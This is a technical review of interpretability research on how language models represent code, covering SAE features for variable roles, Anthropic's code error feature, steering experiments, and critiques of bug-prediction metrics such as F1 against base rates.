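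### Labelling roles with a code property graph

Vasson and colleagues turned each role into a query over a code property graph. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, introduced this kind of graph to search C code for security flaws. It merges three descriptions of a program:

- The syntax tree shows that `highest = price` is an assignment inside an `if` statement.
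- The control flow graph shows the order in which statements can run, including the jump from the end of the loop back to its start.
- The program dependence graph shows which assignments can supply the value a statement uses, and which conditions determine whether the statement runs.

The abstract syntax tree, control flow graph and program dependence graph all have a node for each statement, so a query can begin in one and continue in another. The graphs for this study came from Joern, a code analysis tool. According to Joern's *Code Property Graph*, the same query language works for every programming language the tool supports.

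In simplified form, the query for a most-wanted holder such as `highest` does the following:

1. Find an assignment to the variable inside a loop.
2. Check that the assignment runs only if a comparison between the variable and a new value succeeds, and that it stores the new value. A call to `min` or `max` also counts.
3. Check that every other assignment to the variable is a suitable starting value or a reset.
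4. Reject the variable if it is already a stepper, walker, gatherer or follower.

A variable that records which item won, such as `winner = i` under the same condition, also gets the role.

The queries work on a single file without the rest of the project. They labelled 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, but only 53 were in Ruby. The fixed-value role accounts for 74.4% of the labels, while only 1,499 of about 3.5 million variables are most-wanted holders and 724 are followers.

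### How good the labels are

To check the labels, a human annotator chose one role, or none, for each of 660 variables without seeing what the queries had found. For each role, the sample included 20 variables with that label and 20 that lacked it but had a name that suggested the role, such as `best` for a most-wanted holder. Another 220 variables had no label for any role.

The annotator gave 428 of the variables a role, and the queries had found the same role for 290 of them. The quality varied greatly by role:

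| Role | Precision of the labels | Recall of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most-wanted holder | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| One-way flag | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Gatherer | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Stepper | 0.957 | 0.579 |
| Fixed value | 0.830 | 0.607 |
| Most-recent holder | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| All eleven roles | 0.855 | 0.678 |

Recall is probably higher on ordinary code, because the sample was chosen to include likely misses. Nobody measured how often a second annotator would have agreed with the first.

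In this sample, a third of the "most-recent holder" labels were wrong. Even if all the negative examples are right, a feature that fires equally strongly on every real most-recent holder and on nothing else would have an AUROC of only (0.667 + 1)/2, or about 0.83, against these labels. A probe can score higher by learning the queries' labeling errors as well as the role.

### Three tests and four predictors

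The study used three tests:

| Test | Comparison | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs (4,238) | a variable with the role and a similar variable without the label | yes |
| Role-changing edits (1,698) | the same variable before and after an edit that removes the role | yes |
| Neutral renaming (100 pairs per role) | the same variables before and after they get meaningless names | no |

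The variables in a matched pair are in the same programming language and have the same kind of declaration. As far as possible, they have similar names and similar numbers of loops and branches around them. The edits are a stricter test because they produce minimal pairs. For example, changing `total = total + price` to `total = price` turns `total` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder. Language models reviewed the edits by reading the code, without running it.

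Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a control should hold fixed whatever the claim treats as essential. Renaming a variable doesn't change its role, so a detector of roles should give the same answer before and after.

The models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, with public SAEs at four layers each. Vasson and colleagues compared four predictors at each layer:

- a probe on the model's activations
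- a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations
- a probe on the 64 features that best separated the training pairs
- the one feature among those 64 that did best on validation data

The second predictor shows what the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the last two show how much of the rest a few features can recover.

### Where to read the activation

Because probes do little better than chance at the variable's own token in an assignment, the researchers added a line such as `print(total)` after the statement and read the activation at the variable's name there. At one layer per model, probes at this position scored the original higher than its edited version in 85.6% to 92.0% of pairs. Reading at the end of the unmodified statement works almost as well and needs no change to the program, so it is the better choice for studying ordinary code.

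### What each predictor recovered

The ranges below cover the five models, with each model's score averaged over roles and layers:

| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Correctly ranked edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Probe on SAE reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| Probe on 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| Single feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

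On matched pairs, 64 features do almost as well as the whole reconstruction, so most of the gap between the probe and the single feature comes from using only one feature. The reconstruction itself is a bigger problem on edited pairs, where it lowered the probes' scores by 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points, a clear drop in all five models. The SAE therefore discards some of the activation's information about what the variable does.

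Label errors probably don't explain the whole gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so the labels are exact. Probes on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design.

Single features did worse than a classifier that used only the text of the code. Vasson and colleagues trained this classifier on short runs of characters up to the reading position. It ranked 75.0% of the edited pairs correctly, more than the single features did in any of the five models. For most-wanted holders in matched pairs, the text classifier had an average precision of 0.90, against 0.75 for single features and 0.95 for the probes. (Average precision summarises precision across thresholds, and a constant score would get 0.50 here.) The probes' results are good evidence that the models represent more than these surface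 cues, but the single features' results are not.

Variable names explain little of the probes' success. Renaming the variables lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887, while a classifier that used only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492. The single features' scores barely changed. However, the test left comments and the names of other variables unchanged, so those may still have helped.

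The models did less well when asked about roles directly. Gemma 3 27B did best of the twelve models, answering 72.1% of yes-or-no questions correctly when given eight examples. Probes may therefore recover information that a model does not fully use in its answers.

### Why a good ranking can give wrong answers

The probes usually ranked an original above its edited version, but they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. These made-up scores show how both can be true:

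| Program | Original | After the edit | Matched partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both originals score higher than their edited versions, so both pairs are ranked correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the edited variable in program A is still wrongly counted as positive. Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes that error but misses the original variable in program B.

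The study set its thresholds on matched pairs, where the two variables come from different code. A variable named `total` that starts at zero and changes inside a loop has several signs of a gatherer, and an edit to one line removes only some of them. The score then falls but often stays above the threshold.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of originals accepted and the share of edited versions rejected, was 0.610 to 0.637. The probes often reported a role that was no longer there, rejecting only about 30% of the edited versions, so they must have accepted more than 90% of the originals.

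### Features for wider ideas

Single features have a further problem, which is that many of them seem to track something broader than a role. The features for extremes and Booleans from earlier, which are also active in ordinary prose, are two examples. The feature for steppers is similar, since it is active on a sentence about "the i'th color". All three come from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The last two columns give each feature's AUROC, first on matched pairs and then when comparing all the originals with all the edited versions:

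| Role | Feature's name on Neuronpedia | Matched | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-wanted holder | "highest or lowest extremes" | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| One-way flag | "boolean data types" | 0.949 | 0.354 |
| Stepper | "loop variables and iterators" | 0.764 | 0.536 |

The flag feature appears to do very well on matched pairs, probably because few of the partner variables are Boolean. On edited pairs it does worse than chance, so it tends to be more active after the edit removes the role. This is possibly because letting a flag switch back can add another `True` or `False`, which would make a Boolean feature more active.

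Other choices are even harder to read as roles. The feature for gatherers is labeled "initialization to zero", which would also fit many counters. The one for temporaries is labeled "training data, passwords, dates, books". In layer 9, the search picked the same feature, "assignment with value", for both followers and most-recent holders, with high activation predicting a most-recent holder and low activation a follower. This was possible because the search accepted any feature that separated the pairs, regardless of which group the feature was more active on.

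The researchers examined these features on 41 hand-picked snippets, which don't show how often each feature is active on other inputs. But the scores on edited pairs support the same conclusion for the three features in the table.

### Single features as detectors

These results support describing some features as related to roles, but they don't justify using any of the tested features as a detector. Even the probes would raise far too many false alarms for rare roles. Before renaming, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.830 on the pairs selected for that test. Suppose a detector catches 83% of most-wanted holders and wrongly flags 17% of other variables. Only about 1 in 2,350 variables is labelled a most-wanted holder, so only about 1 in 480 flagged variables would be one. The true rate should be better than this, because ordinary variables should be easier to reject than matched partners.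 However, a single feature is a weaker classifier than a probe.

At a fixed threshold, detection also depends on how the code implements a role. The single features caught 89.5% of steppers in `for` loops but only 62.4% of those updated in other ways. Their AUROC was similar for both groups (0.728 and 0.757), so AUROC alone would not reveal this difference.

The study may have missed a better feature, since it covered only four layers per model and one SAE at each. Its main comparison also chose features using matched pairs, which can favour a feature for extremes or Booleans over one for the variable's role. Using edited pairs to choose features would put more weight on how the variable changes. Holding out whole repositories would also make the final test stronger, since the study separated copied code but not all files from the same project.

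### Steering with role features

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether these directions control the programs a model writes. They used short Python problems with three tests each, from a collection called Mostly Basic Programming Problems. To suppress a role, they removed a feature's direction from the model's weights. The table counts cases where both the unsteered program and the reference solution contained the role:

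| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed | Tests passed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

The last column counts only cases where the role also disappeared. Removing a direction often removed the role, but usually left a program that failed its tests. The role changed and the tests passed only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often for selected features than for random ones, and the uncertainty intervals all included zero. For most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, the selected feature suppressed the role every time, but so did at least one random feature.

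Without steering, the models also solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks respectively, which left few working programs in which to look for a clean change of role.

Adding a direction had less effect. For the features shown in detail in Gemma 2 2B, it produced the missing role in only 10% to 19% of eligible cases. Steering towards steppers raised the share of programs with a call to `range` by 20.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9.3 in Gemma 3 4B, counting only cases where both programs parsed. This increase would be consistent with either a feature for loops or one for steppers.

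In individual programs, gaining the target role and passing the tests did not always go together. One program correctly checked whether a piece of text occurred inside any string in a list. Steering towards walkers added a walker, but the program then checked for equality instead and passed only one of its three tests. Another program, which calculated the volume of a cuboid, started passing its tests after steering but still did not contain the target role.

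A separate experiment tested steering strengths to find one that would add a role without lowering correctness by more than five percentage points. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero, meaning no steering. The exception was the most-wanted holder in Gemma 2 2B. Of its five eligible test problems, the SAE direction added the role in four, the probe direction in three and a random direction in one. Each direction produced only one program that had the role and passed its tests.

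## The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known SAE feature for code is older than most of the studies described so far. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to many kinds of error in several programming languages. The paper can look newer than it is because it reached arXiv only in May 2026. They started from one faulty program on which the feature was active, rather than from labels, and then wrote more examples to rule out simpler explanations. The feature is called 1M/1013764 because it is number 1,013,764 in the smallest of their three SAEs.

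### From a misspelling to "errors in code"

The first example was an interactive Python session with a misspelled variable:

```python
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature was active almost continuously once the model reached `rihgt`. Each further test counted against a narrower description:

| Test | Active? | Description it counts against |
|---|---|---|
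| The same misspelling in C and Scheme | yes | Python errors |
| "turn rihgt" in a request for directions | no | typos of any kind |
| `1 / 0` in Python | yes | typos in code |
| `repeat("hello", -1)`, where `repeat` prints a message n times | yes | typos in code |

In the dataset, the feature also activated on array overflows, false assertions, strings added to integers and programs that exit with an error code. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but did not claim that it covers every kind. They suspected that many other features represent errors too.

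The last test in the table runs without error in Python. `repeat` loops over `range(n)`, and `range(-1)` is empty, so the call prints nothing. Anthropic called this "invalid input", which is a reasonable guess about what the programmer wanted, but if the labels came from an interpreter, the activation would count as a false alarm.

Even the misspelling `rihgt` gets different labels in different languages. C requires a declaration before a variable's first use, so the compiler rejects the program. Python and Scheme look the name up only when the function runs, and a later line could define it as a global variable. In those two languages, the feature's activity at the misspelled name is therefore a prediction of an error.

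An important control is a function whose parameter is also spelled `rihgt`, since that code would run correctly in all three languages. Without it, the misspelling tests can't show whether the feature responds to an undefined variable or to an unusual spelling in code. All three prompts were also terminal sessions ending in a command that should produce an error message, so the feature might partly track whether such a message is about to appear.

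### What a compiler would make of the strongest examples

Templeton and colleagues also print eight short extracts from the texts that activated the feature most strongly:

| Extract | Setting | What a compiler or interpreter would do |
|---|---|---|
| `function thisFunctionCrashes() undefinedVariable() end` | Lua session | Accept the definition, and fail if something calls it |
| `urlopen('https://wrong.host.badssl.com/')` | Python | Accept it; the request should fail, and the next line catches the error |
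| `(/ 1 0)` inside a macro | Lisp | Divide by zero while expanding the macro |
| `PyImport(badmod)` | apparently BASIC calling Python | Accept it; the import should fail, and the next line checks for that |
| `t.hahahaICrash();` | C++ template | Accept the definition, but reject calls with a type that lacks this method |
| `exit 1` | script pasted into a chat | Accept it, and report failure to whatever ran the script |
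| `*((void*)0) = 0xDEAD;` | C-style code in a discussion | Reject it |
| `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1` | end of an online post | Accept it in a language with such loops, and never finish |

Only the attempt to write to address zero is certain to fail in an ordinary compiler. It fails because it uses a `void*` pointer, which doesn't specify a data type, and C and C++ don't allow a program to store a number through such a pointer. With an `int*` to the same address, the line would compile and probably crash when it ran.

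The Lisp macro also fails before the program itself starts. The C++ case depends on code outside the extract, because a compiler can't check whether `t` has a method called `hahahaICrash` without the type of `t`. It accepts the template until other code uses it.

Most of these extracts look like deliberate demonstrations of failure, not bugs that someone overlooked. Six of the eight also contain words or names that suggest trouble, such as "crash", "bad", "error" or "unsafe". The examples leave at least three readings open:

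- Mistake: the code does something its programmer presumably did not intend.
- Expected failure: something is going to fail, whether or not anyone intended it.
- Talk of failure: the text contains words about things going wrong.

`exit 1` and the caught web request count against the first reading, because both are sensible code. The hand-written tests count against the third, because `left + rihgt` and `1 / 0` contain no words about failure. Expected failure fits best because it covers seven of the eight extracts, but it doesn't fit the endless loop or `repeat("hello", -1)`. The feature may well respond to a mixture of all three.

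### Steering the feature

Three interventions tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. In the first, the researchers gave the model a correct version of `add` and clamped the feature to three times its highest recorded activation. The model invented an error message that `+` doesn't support two integers, an error Python never produces. The message also gave the error's location as line 3 of a file called `add.py`, although the program was an interactive session with no such file.

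In the second, they gave the model the misspelled version and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Without steering, the model correctly predicted a `NameError` for `rihgt`. With steering, it predicted 3, the answer the correct program would give. With steering and an extra `>>>` at the end of the prompt, which marks a new line of input, the model rewrote the function with the right spelling. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt.

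The first two results would also fit a feature that only predicts error messages, since raising it would produce a message and lowering it would produce normal output. The rewrite is harder to explain that way because the model changed the code itself, but that result comes from a single prompt. None of the three results was compared with the effect of clamping random features equally hard.

Clamping the feature to a negative value was also an extreme intervention, because this SAE's features are never negative in ordinary use. Ablating the feature, by setting it to zero, would have been a better test.

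### The addition feature

The same study describes a feature that running the code could label much more cleanly. Feature 1M/697189 is active on the names of functions that add numbers, and at the end of their definitions. It even follows one function into another:

```python
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y
def goo(x, y):
    return x * y
def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)
tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

Here the feature is active on `bar`, whose own definition contains no plus sign. If `bar` calls `goo` instead, the feature is inactive. The two versions are close to an ideal minimal pair, since changing one name reverses the label.

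There is also some causal evidence. The feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect when the model had to work out the result of code with an addition function. The researchers also asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. When they clamped the feature to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

To label a function by execution, call it on random pairs of integers and compare each result with x + y. Some inputs are useless for this. Multiplication gives the same result as addition when xy = x + y, which rearranges to:

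(x − 1)(y − 1) = 1

The only integer solutions are (0, 0) and (2, 2), so almost any pair will do. For functions built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of an accidental match. If a function's formula has degree d and is not x + y, inputs drawn at random from N values match the sum with a probability of at most d/N. For a formula of degree 2 and 1,000 possible values, that is at most 0.2% for one call and 0.0004% for two independent calls. Functions with conditions or loops have no such guarantee.

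Execution can also separate the operation from the symbol:

| Body of `bar` | Contains `+` | Returns the sum |
|---|---|---|
| `return x + y` | yes | yes |
| `return x - (-y)` | no | yes |
| `return (x + 0) * y` | yes | no |
| `return x * y` | no | no |

A feature for addition should be active on `bar` in the first two cases. A feature that traces a function back to a plus sign should be active in the first and third. The published examples include only the first and last kinds of case, either directly or through a second function. A function that multiplies but is named `add` would be another useful case.

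### Missed errors and false alarms

Nobody has published the code error feature's sensitivity, the share of errors on which it is active. Templeton and colleagues say sensitivity is hard to measure for any feature because it is difficult to generate unbiased examples of a concept. They report specificity for four simpler features, but not for the code error feature.

Turner, Jermyn and Batson, who were members of the team, later tested the sensitivity of the simpler features in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 passages, then checked whether the concept's feature was active anywhere in the most relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive in most of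 the relevant passages. For example, the brain science feature was inactive throughout a passage about nerve fibres that fail to grow through scar tissue.

When the brain science feature missed a passage, the researchers could often find a related feature that was active. Code errors could easily be split among features in the same way, as the team suspected. The SAE's size is also a concern, because *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs.

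*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post written soon after the paper, focuses mainly on false alarms. It argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. By Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that the feature's name fits less than 10% of its activations.

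The post then describes a hypothetical alarm that shuts down an AI when the code error feature fires too often, and argues that it would either raise too many false alarms or miss some errors. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no counts for the code error feature itself.

One commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions. Suppose the feature has an activation of 8 on each of 10 tokens with real errors and 0.5 on each of 90 other tokens. Its ordinary precision is 10%, but its precision weighted by activation is 64%, because real errors account for 80 of the 125 units of total activation. The weighted figure is more informative about what the feature contributes to the model, but ordinary precision at the chosen threshold matters more if the feature is used to flag errors.

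The same commenter cited the steering experiment as evidence that weak activations of other features don't also represent code errors. But clamping the code error feature to −5 times its maximum activation could overpower whatever those features contribute.

### Features with similar names in open models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the code error feature. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers can't run new programs through the original SAE. They can look for similar features in open models, and Neuronpedia has one in Gemma 2 9B that GPT-4o mini described as "the presence of syntax errors in code". The table compares it with two others on the site:

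| Model and layer | Description on Neuronpedia | Active on | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | the presence of syntax errors in code | 0.675% of tokens | spaces and tabs |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 9 | syntax errors or invalid commands in code | 0.054% of tokens | names from programming frameworks, such as `WebServlet` |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 31 | raising or throwing errors | 0.035% of tokens | `throw` and its variants |

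The evidence for the Gemma 2 9B description is much weaker than the evidence for Anthropic's feature, which at least passed some hand-written tests. The Gemma feature is active on about 1 token in 148, or roughly 21,000 of the 3.1 million tokens that Neuronpedia used from the Pile. The Pile is mostly prose, so syntax errors are unlikely to be that common. The feature tends to activate on spaces and tabs, so it might track indentation or layout. Researchers could check this with a parser by comparing the feature's activity in broken files with its activity in matched files that parse.

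The Gemma 2 2B feature has almost the same description but promotes quite different tokens, so the similar descriptions are poor evidence that the two features share a concept. The Gemma 3 12B feature has a clearer effect on the next token, but its name fits error handling better than errors, because throwing an exception is normal in a correct program.

Closer testing has changed or discredited similar descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) presents an automated agent that tests its own descriptions on new text. Neuronpedia described one feature in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B as responding to mentions of Java exceptions, but the agent found that it mainly detects the string `IllegalArgument`. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined another Gemma 2 9B feature, described as "coding syntax" and elements of web development. A sentence about HTML written to fit that description did not activate the feature. A sentence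 based on a new description, which mentioned the programming language Dart, produced an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

The most similar later SAE study, by Tahimic and Cheng, is about program correctness in general. In July 2026, Anthropic found a closer parallel to the code error feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces this method, the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token now or later.

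Anthropic reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the lens shows the word "ERROR". Each direction in the lens already belongs to a token, so nobody has to name a feature after its top examples. But the direction for "ERROR" is, by construction, a tendency to write that word, so the result can't separate recognising a mistake from preparing to mention one.

### A grid of errors and languages

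A better test would cross kinds of error with programming languages and take every label from a tool. *PyMETA* (2026), which evaluates how well models diagnose students' code, distinguishes three stages at which a Python program can go wrong: while Python parses it, while it runs, and after it finishes with the wrong answer. The rows below follow that order:

| Fault | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
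| Missing closing bracket | syntax error | compile error | syntax error |
| Undefined variable | run-time error | compile error | run-time error |
| `"3" + 1` | run-time error | valid, moves a pointer | valid, gives `"31"` |
| `1 / 0` | run-time error | compiles, but the result is undefined | valid, gives `Infinity` |
| Reading item 5 of a 3-item list | run-time error | compiles, but the result is undefined | valid, gives `undefined` |
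| `-` instead of `+` in `add` | fails its test | fails its test | fails its test |

The valid cells are the most informative, because the same text is an error in one language and not in another. A feature that tracks errors should distinguish `1 / 0` in Python from `1 / 0` in JavaScript. Where C leaves the result undefined, the program may appear to work, so those labels should come from a run with sanitizers, which are compiler options that add checks for such faults.

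Each program needs a matched version without the fault, such as `1 / 2` for `1 / 0`. For the undefined variable, four versions are better, with the parameter and its use each spelled `right` or `rihgt`. The versions with matching spellings work and the other two fail, so an unusual spelling alone can't explain the score. The set should also include valid code that looks wrong, since *PyMETA* found that models sometimes report a syntax error in such code.

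Each of the 18 cells has 100 pairs. To count as more than luck, a feature should be more active on the faulty program in at least 65 of a cell's pairs. A feature with no information would reach 65 in a given cell about 0.2% of the time, which is low enough to allow for 18 tests. In the valid cells, a score that high would count against the name "code error". Sensitivity should be reported separately for each cell, using a single activation threshold fixed in advance on correct programs.

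Four more Python programs would separate the three readings of the original examples:

| Program | Mistake | Expected failure | Talk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt`, with `rihgt` undefined | active | active | inactive |
| `left - right` in a function called `add` | active | inactive | inactive |
| `sys.exit(1)` when an input file is missing | inactive | active | inactive |
| A function called `crash` that returns 5 | inactive | inactive | active |

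Each program should appear both in a terminal session and in the middle of a source file, where no error message would follow. If the feature is active on `left + rihgt` only in the terminal, "error message coming" would be a better name for it than "code error".

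## Features that predict buggy programs

The search for Anthropic's code error feature began with one faulty program. Two studies from 2025 started with many labelled programs and looked for features that separated correct programs from buggy ones. Tahimic and Cheng based their labels on test results, while Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used bug fixes. Both studies report F1 scores above 0.8, but a detector that flags every program as buggy would match or beat some of their results.

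### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems from the collection that Vasson and colleagues later used for steering. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

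They searched all 26 layers with Gemma Scope, leaving out features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of ordinary text. To predict failure, they chose the feature with the highest t-statistic:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero activations, N is the number of programs, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark failing and passing programs. They found a feature that predicts success by swapping the groups. For steering, they chose two other features, the ones that differed most between the groups in how often they activated, so they did not test the effects of the features that predict success and failure.

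The failure feature had an F1 of 0.821 (precision 0.703, recall 0.985), and the success feature had an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. However, both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, so they ranked programs about equally well.

The difference in F1 comes mostly from the base rate. Only 29.9% of the programs passed, and the reported percentages fit a test set of 116 passing and 272 failing programs. From these counts, one can work out what each feature did and what a detector with no information would score:

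| | Failure feature | Always "fail" | Success feature | Always "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged, of 388 | 381 | 388 | 265 | 388 |
| Flagged correctly | 268 | 272 | 96 | 116 |
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.362 | 0.299 |
| Recall | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.603 | 0.500 |

The failure feature does slightly worse than always predicting failure. It flags 113 of the 116 programs that pass, so it would be useless as an alarm. The success feature beats its baseline and has clearly higher balanced accuracy than the failure feature, though its F1 is much lower. When it doesn't fire, 84% of the programs fail, compared with 70% overall. At these thresholds, the evidence suggests an asymmetry in the opposite direction, with the success feature predicting better.

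A threshold chosen for F1 would produce this pattern. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flagged programs and the number of failing ones. Flagging one more program, with probability r of failing, adds 2r to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if r is greater than F1/2. At an F1 of 0.82, flagging any program with more than a 41% chance of failing raises the expected score. When the average chance is 70% and the feature is weak, nearly all programs exceed 41%.

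Tahimic and Cheng also tested the failure feature on the chat-tuned version of the model, where it had an F1 of 0.772. That version passed 38.4% of the problems, so always predicting failure would give an F1 of 0.762.

### Why F1 rises with temperature

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. When Tahimic and Cheng raised it from 0 to 1.4, the failure feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, which they take as a sign that error detection is robust. But they read the feature's activation before the model samples its first token, so temperature can change only the test results, not the activation on a given prompt.

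A classifier that always predicts failure has an F1 of 0.986 when about 97% of programs fail. A small model at a temperature of 1.4 could easily fail that often, because one badly chosen token can break a program. A higher failure rate is therefore enough to explain the higher F1. It would also explain why the success feature got worse, since always predicting success would have an F1 of 0.06 if 3% of programs passed.

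AUROC is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on the base rate. An AUROC of 0.6 from 388 programs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.66, so the features probably carry some information about the outcome, but not much.

### Reading the difficulty of the task

A feature read before the first line of code can at most detect something about the prompt that makes failure more likely, since there is no code yet to contain a bug. The failure feature must be active on at least 381 of the 388 prompts, unless its threshold is below zero. Since every prompt ends in `# Solution:`, the feature may respond mainly to that format, with small differences in strength between problems.

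Tahimic and Cheng describe the feature as a detector of anomalies such as null values, because it promotes tokens like `None`. It also promotes foreign words, which they acknowledge is a sign that it is still polysemantic. However, the promoted tokens show how the feature affects the model's output, not what activates it.

A linear probe at the same position can predict correctness much better, at least in another model. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 444 programming-contest problems, of which the model solved 40.1%. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt. Even the length classifier scored higher than Tahimic and Cheng's features did on their problems.

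To control for length, Di Cicco predicted each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from the prompt's length, subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe. The retrained probe still had an AUROC of 0.842, so length explains little of its success. The margins of error, about 0.01, come from 50 splits of the same 444 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger.

Problem difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation than length. The problems range from easy to hard, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the hard ones. A useful baseline would predict failure from the published difficulty rating alone.

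Sampling many programs for each prompt would show the limit of predicting bugs from activations at the end of the prompt. If 12 of 20 programs fail, no feature there can identify which 12, because the activations are the same for all 20. At best, a feature can predict the 60% failure rate, which is also a better label than the result of a single attempt.

### Correct code or any code

The steering results are more informative about the model, though modest. Steering fixed 4.04% of failing programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones, which works out to 11 and 17 programs in the test set. Steering every program would therefore reduce the number of passes from 116 to 110.

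Some fixes were real improvements. For a problem about counting characters, the unsteered program returned zero for every character, while the steered one looped over the string and counted them. But a comparison with no steering is a weak test of significance, because nothing can change without steering, so even one fix would look like an effect. Other disturbances also fix some programs. Removing the control feature's direction from the weights fixed 5.5% of the failures, more than steering with the chosen feature did.

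Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. At their threshold, the feature flags 98% of programs, so this would hardly differ from steering every time. Steering only when the success feature is inactive would be more selective. If the same rates applied to those 123 programs, steering would fix about 4 and break about 3.

The strongest causal result comes from weight orthogonalisation, which stops every layer from writing along a given direction. Removing the direction of the "correct" steering feature broke 97 of the 116 programs that had passed (83.6%), compared with 22 (19.0%) for the control direction, so the model evidently depends on the first direction for something.

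The broken outputs suggest that the feature represents the act of writing code rather than the code's correctness. The model often produced only comments or an empty string, and some of the comments were relevant to the task. The feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. A direction that helps the model begin or lay out a program would be just as necessary for correct code as one that represents correctness, since an empty program fails every test.

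One way to test whether the direction matters for correctness or only for getting started is to give the model the function's first line and one statement of each program. If the direction matters only for getting started, removing it should then do much less damage. The test should also use a parser to count how many programs are still valid. Removing a direction for correctness should turn working programs into wrong ones that still parse. It should also change failing programs, which the pass rate can't show.

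Steering towards "correct" also raised the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the three tests by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it by 12.7 points. Tahimic and Cheng infer that tests matter more than the description for writing correct code. The 12.7-point drop is hard to interpret because the model mostly repeated the digit 8 at that steering strength. Deleting either the tests or the description from the prompt would check their inference more directly.

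### Buggy and fixed Java functions

Melo and colleagues studied finished code, which makes the label "buggy" more natural. They used three collections in which every buggy Java function comes with its fixed version, and ran the functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they ranked SAE features by the average size of the change within a pair:

Δⱼ = (1/N) × Σ |fⱼ(buggy) − fⱼ(fixed)|

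The top features were the input to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified each function as buggy or fixed without access to that function's other version.

Because Δ uses absolute values, it measures how much a feature changes but not whether it changes in a consistent direction. A feature that rises by 3 in half the pairs and falls by 3 in the other half gets a Δ of 3, the same as one that always rises by 3. The random forest may still ignore features with inconsistent changes, but a shortlist based on the average signed change would contain fewer of them.

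These are the best results for each collection:

| Collection | Source of the bugs | Pairs | Test functions, about | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | recent commits | 90 | 36 | 0.89 (Gemma) |
| HumanEval | planted | 162 | 65 | 0.67 (Gemma) |
| Defects4J | older open-source projects | 488 | 195 | 0.76 (GPT-2) |

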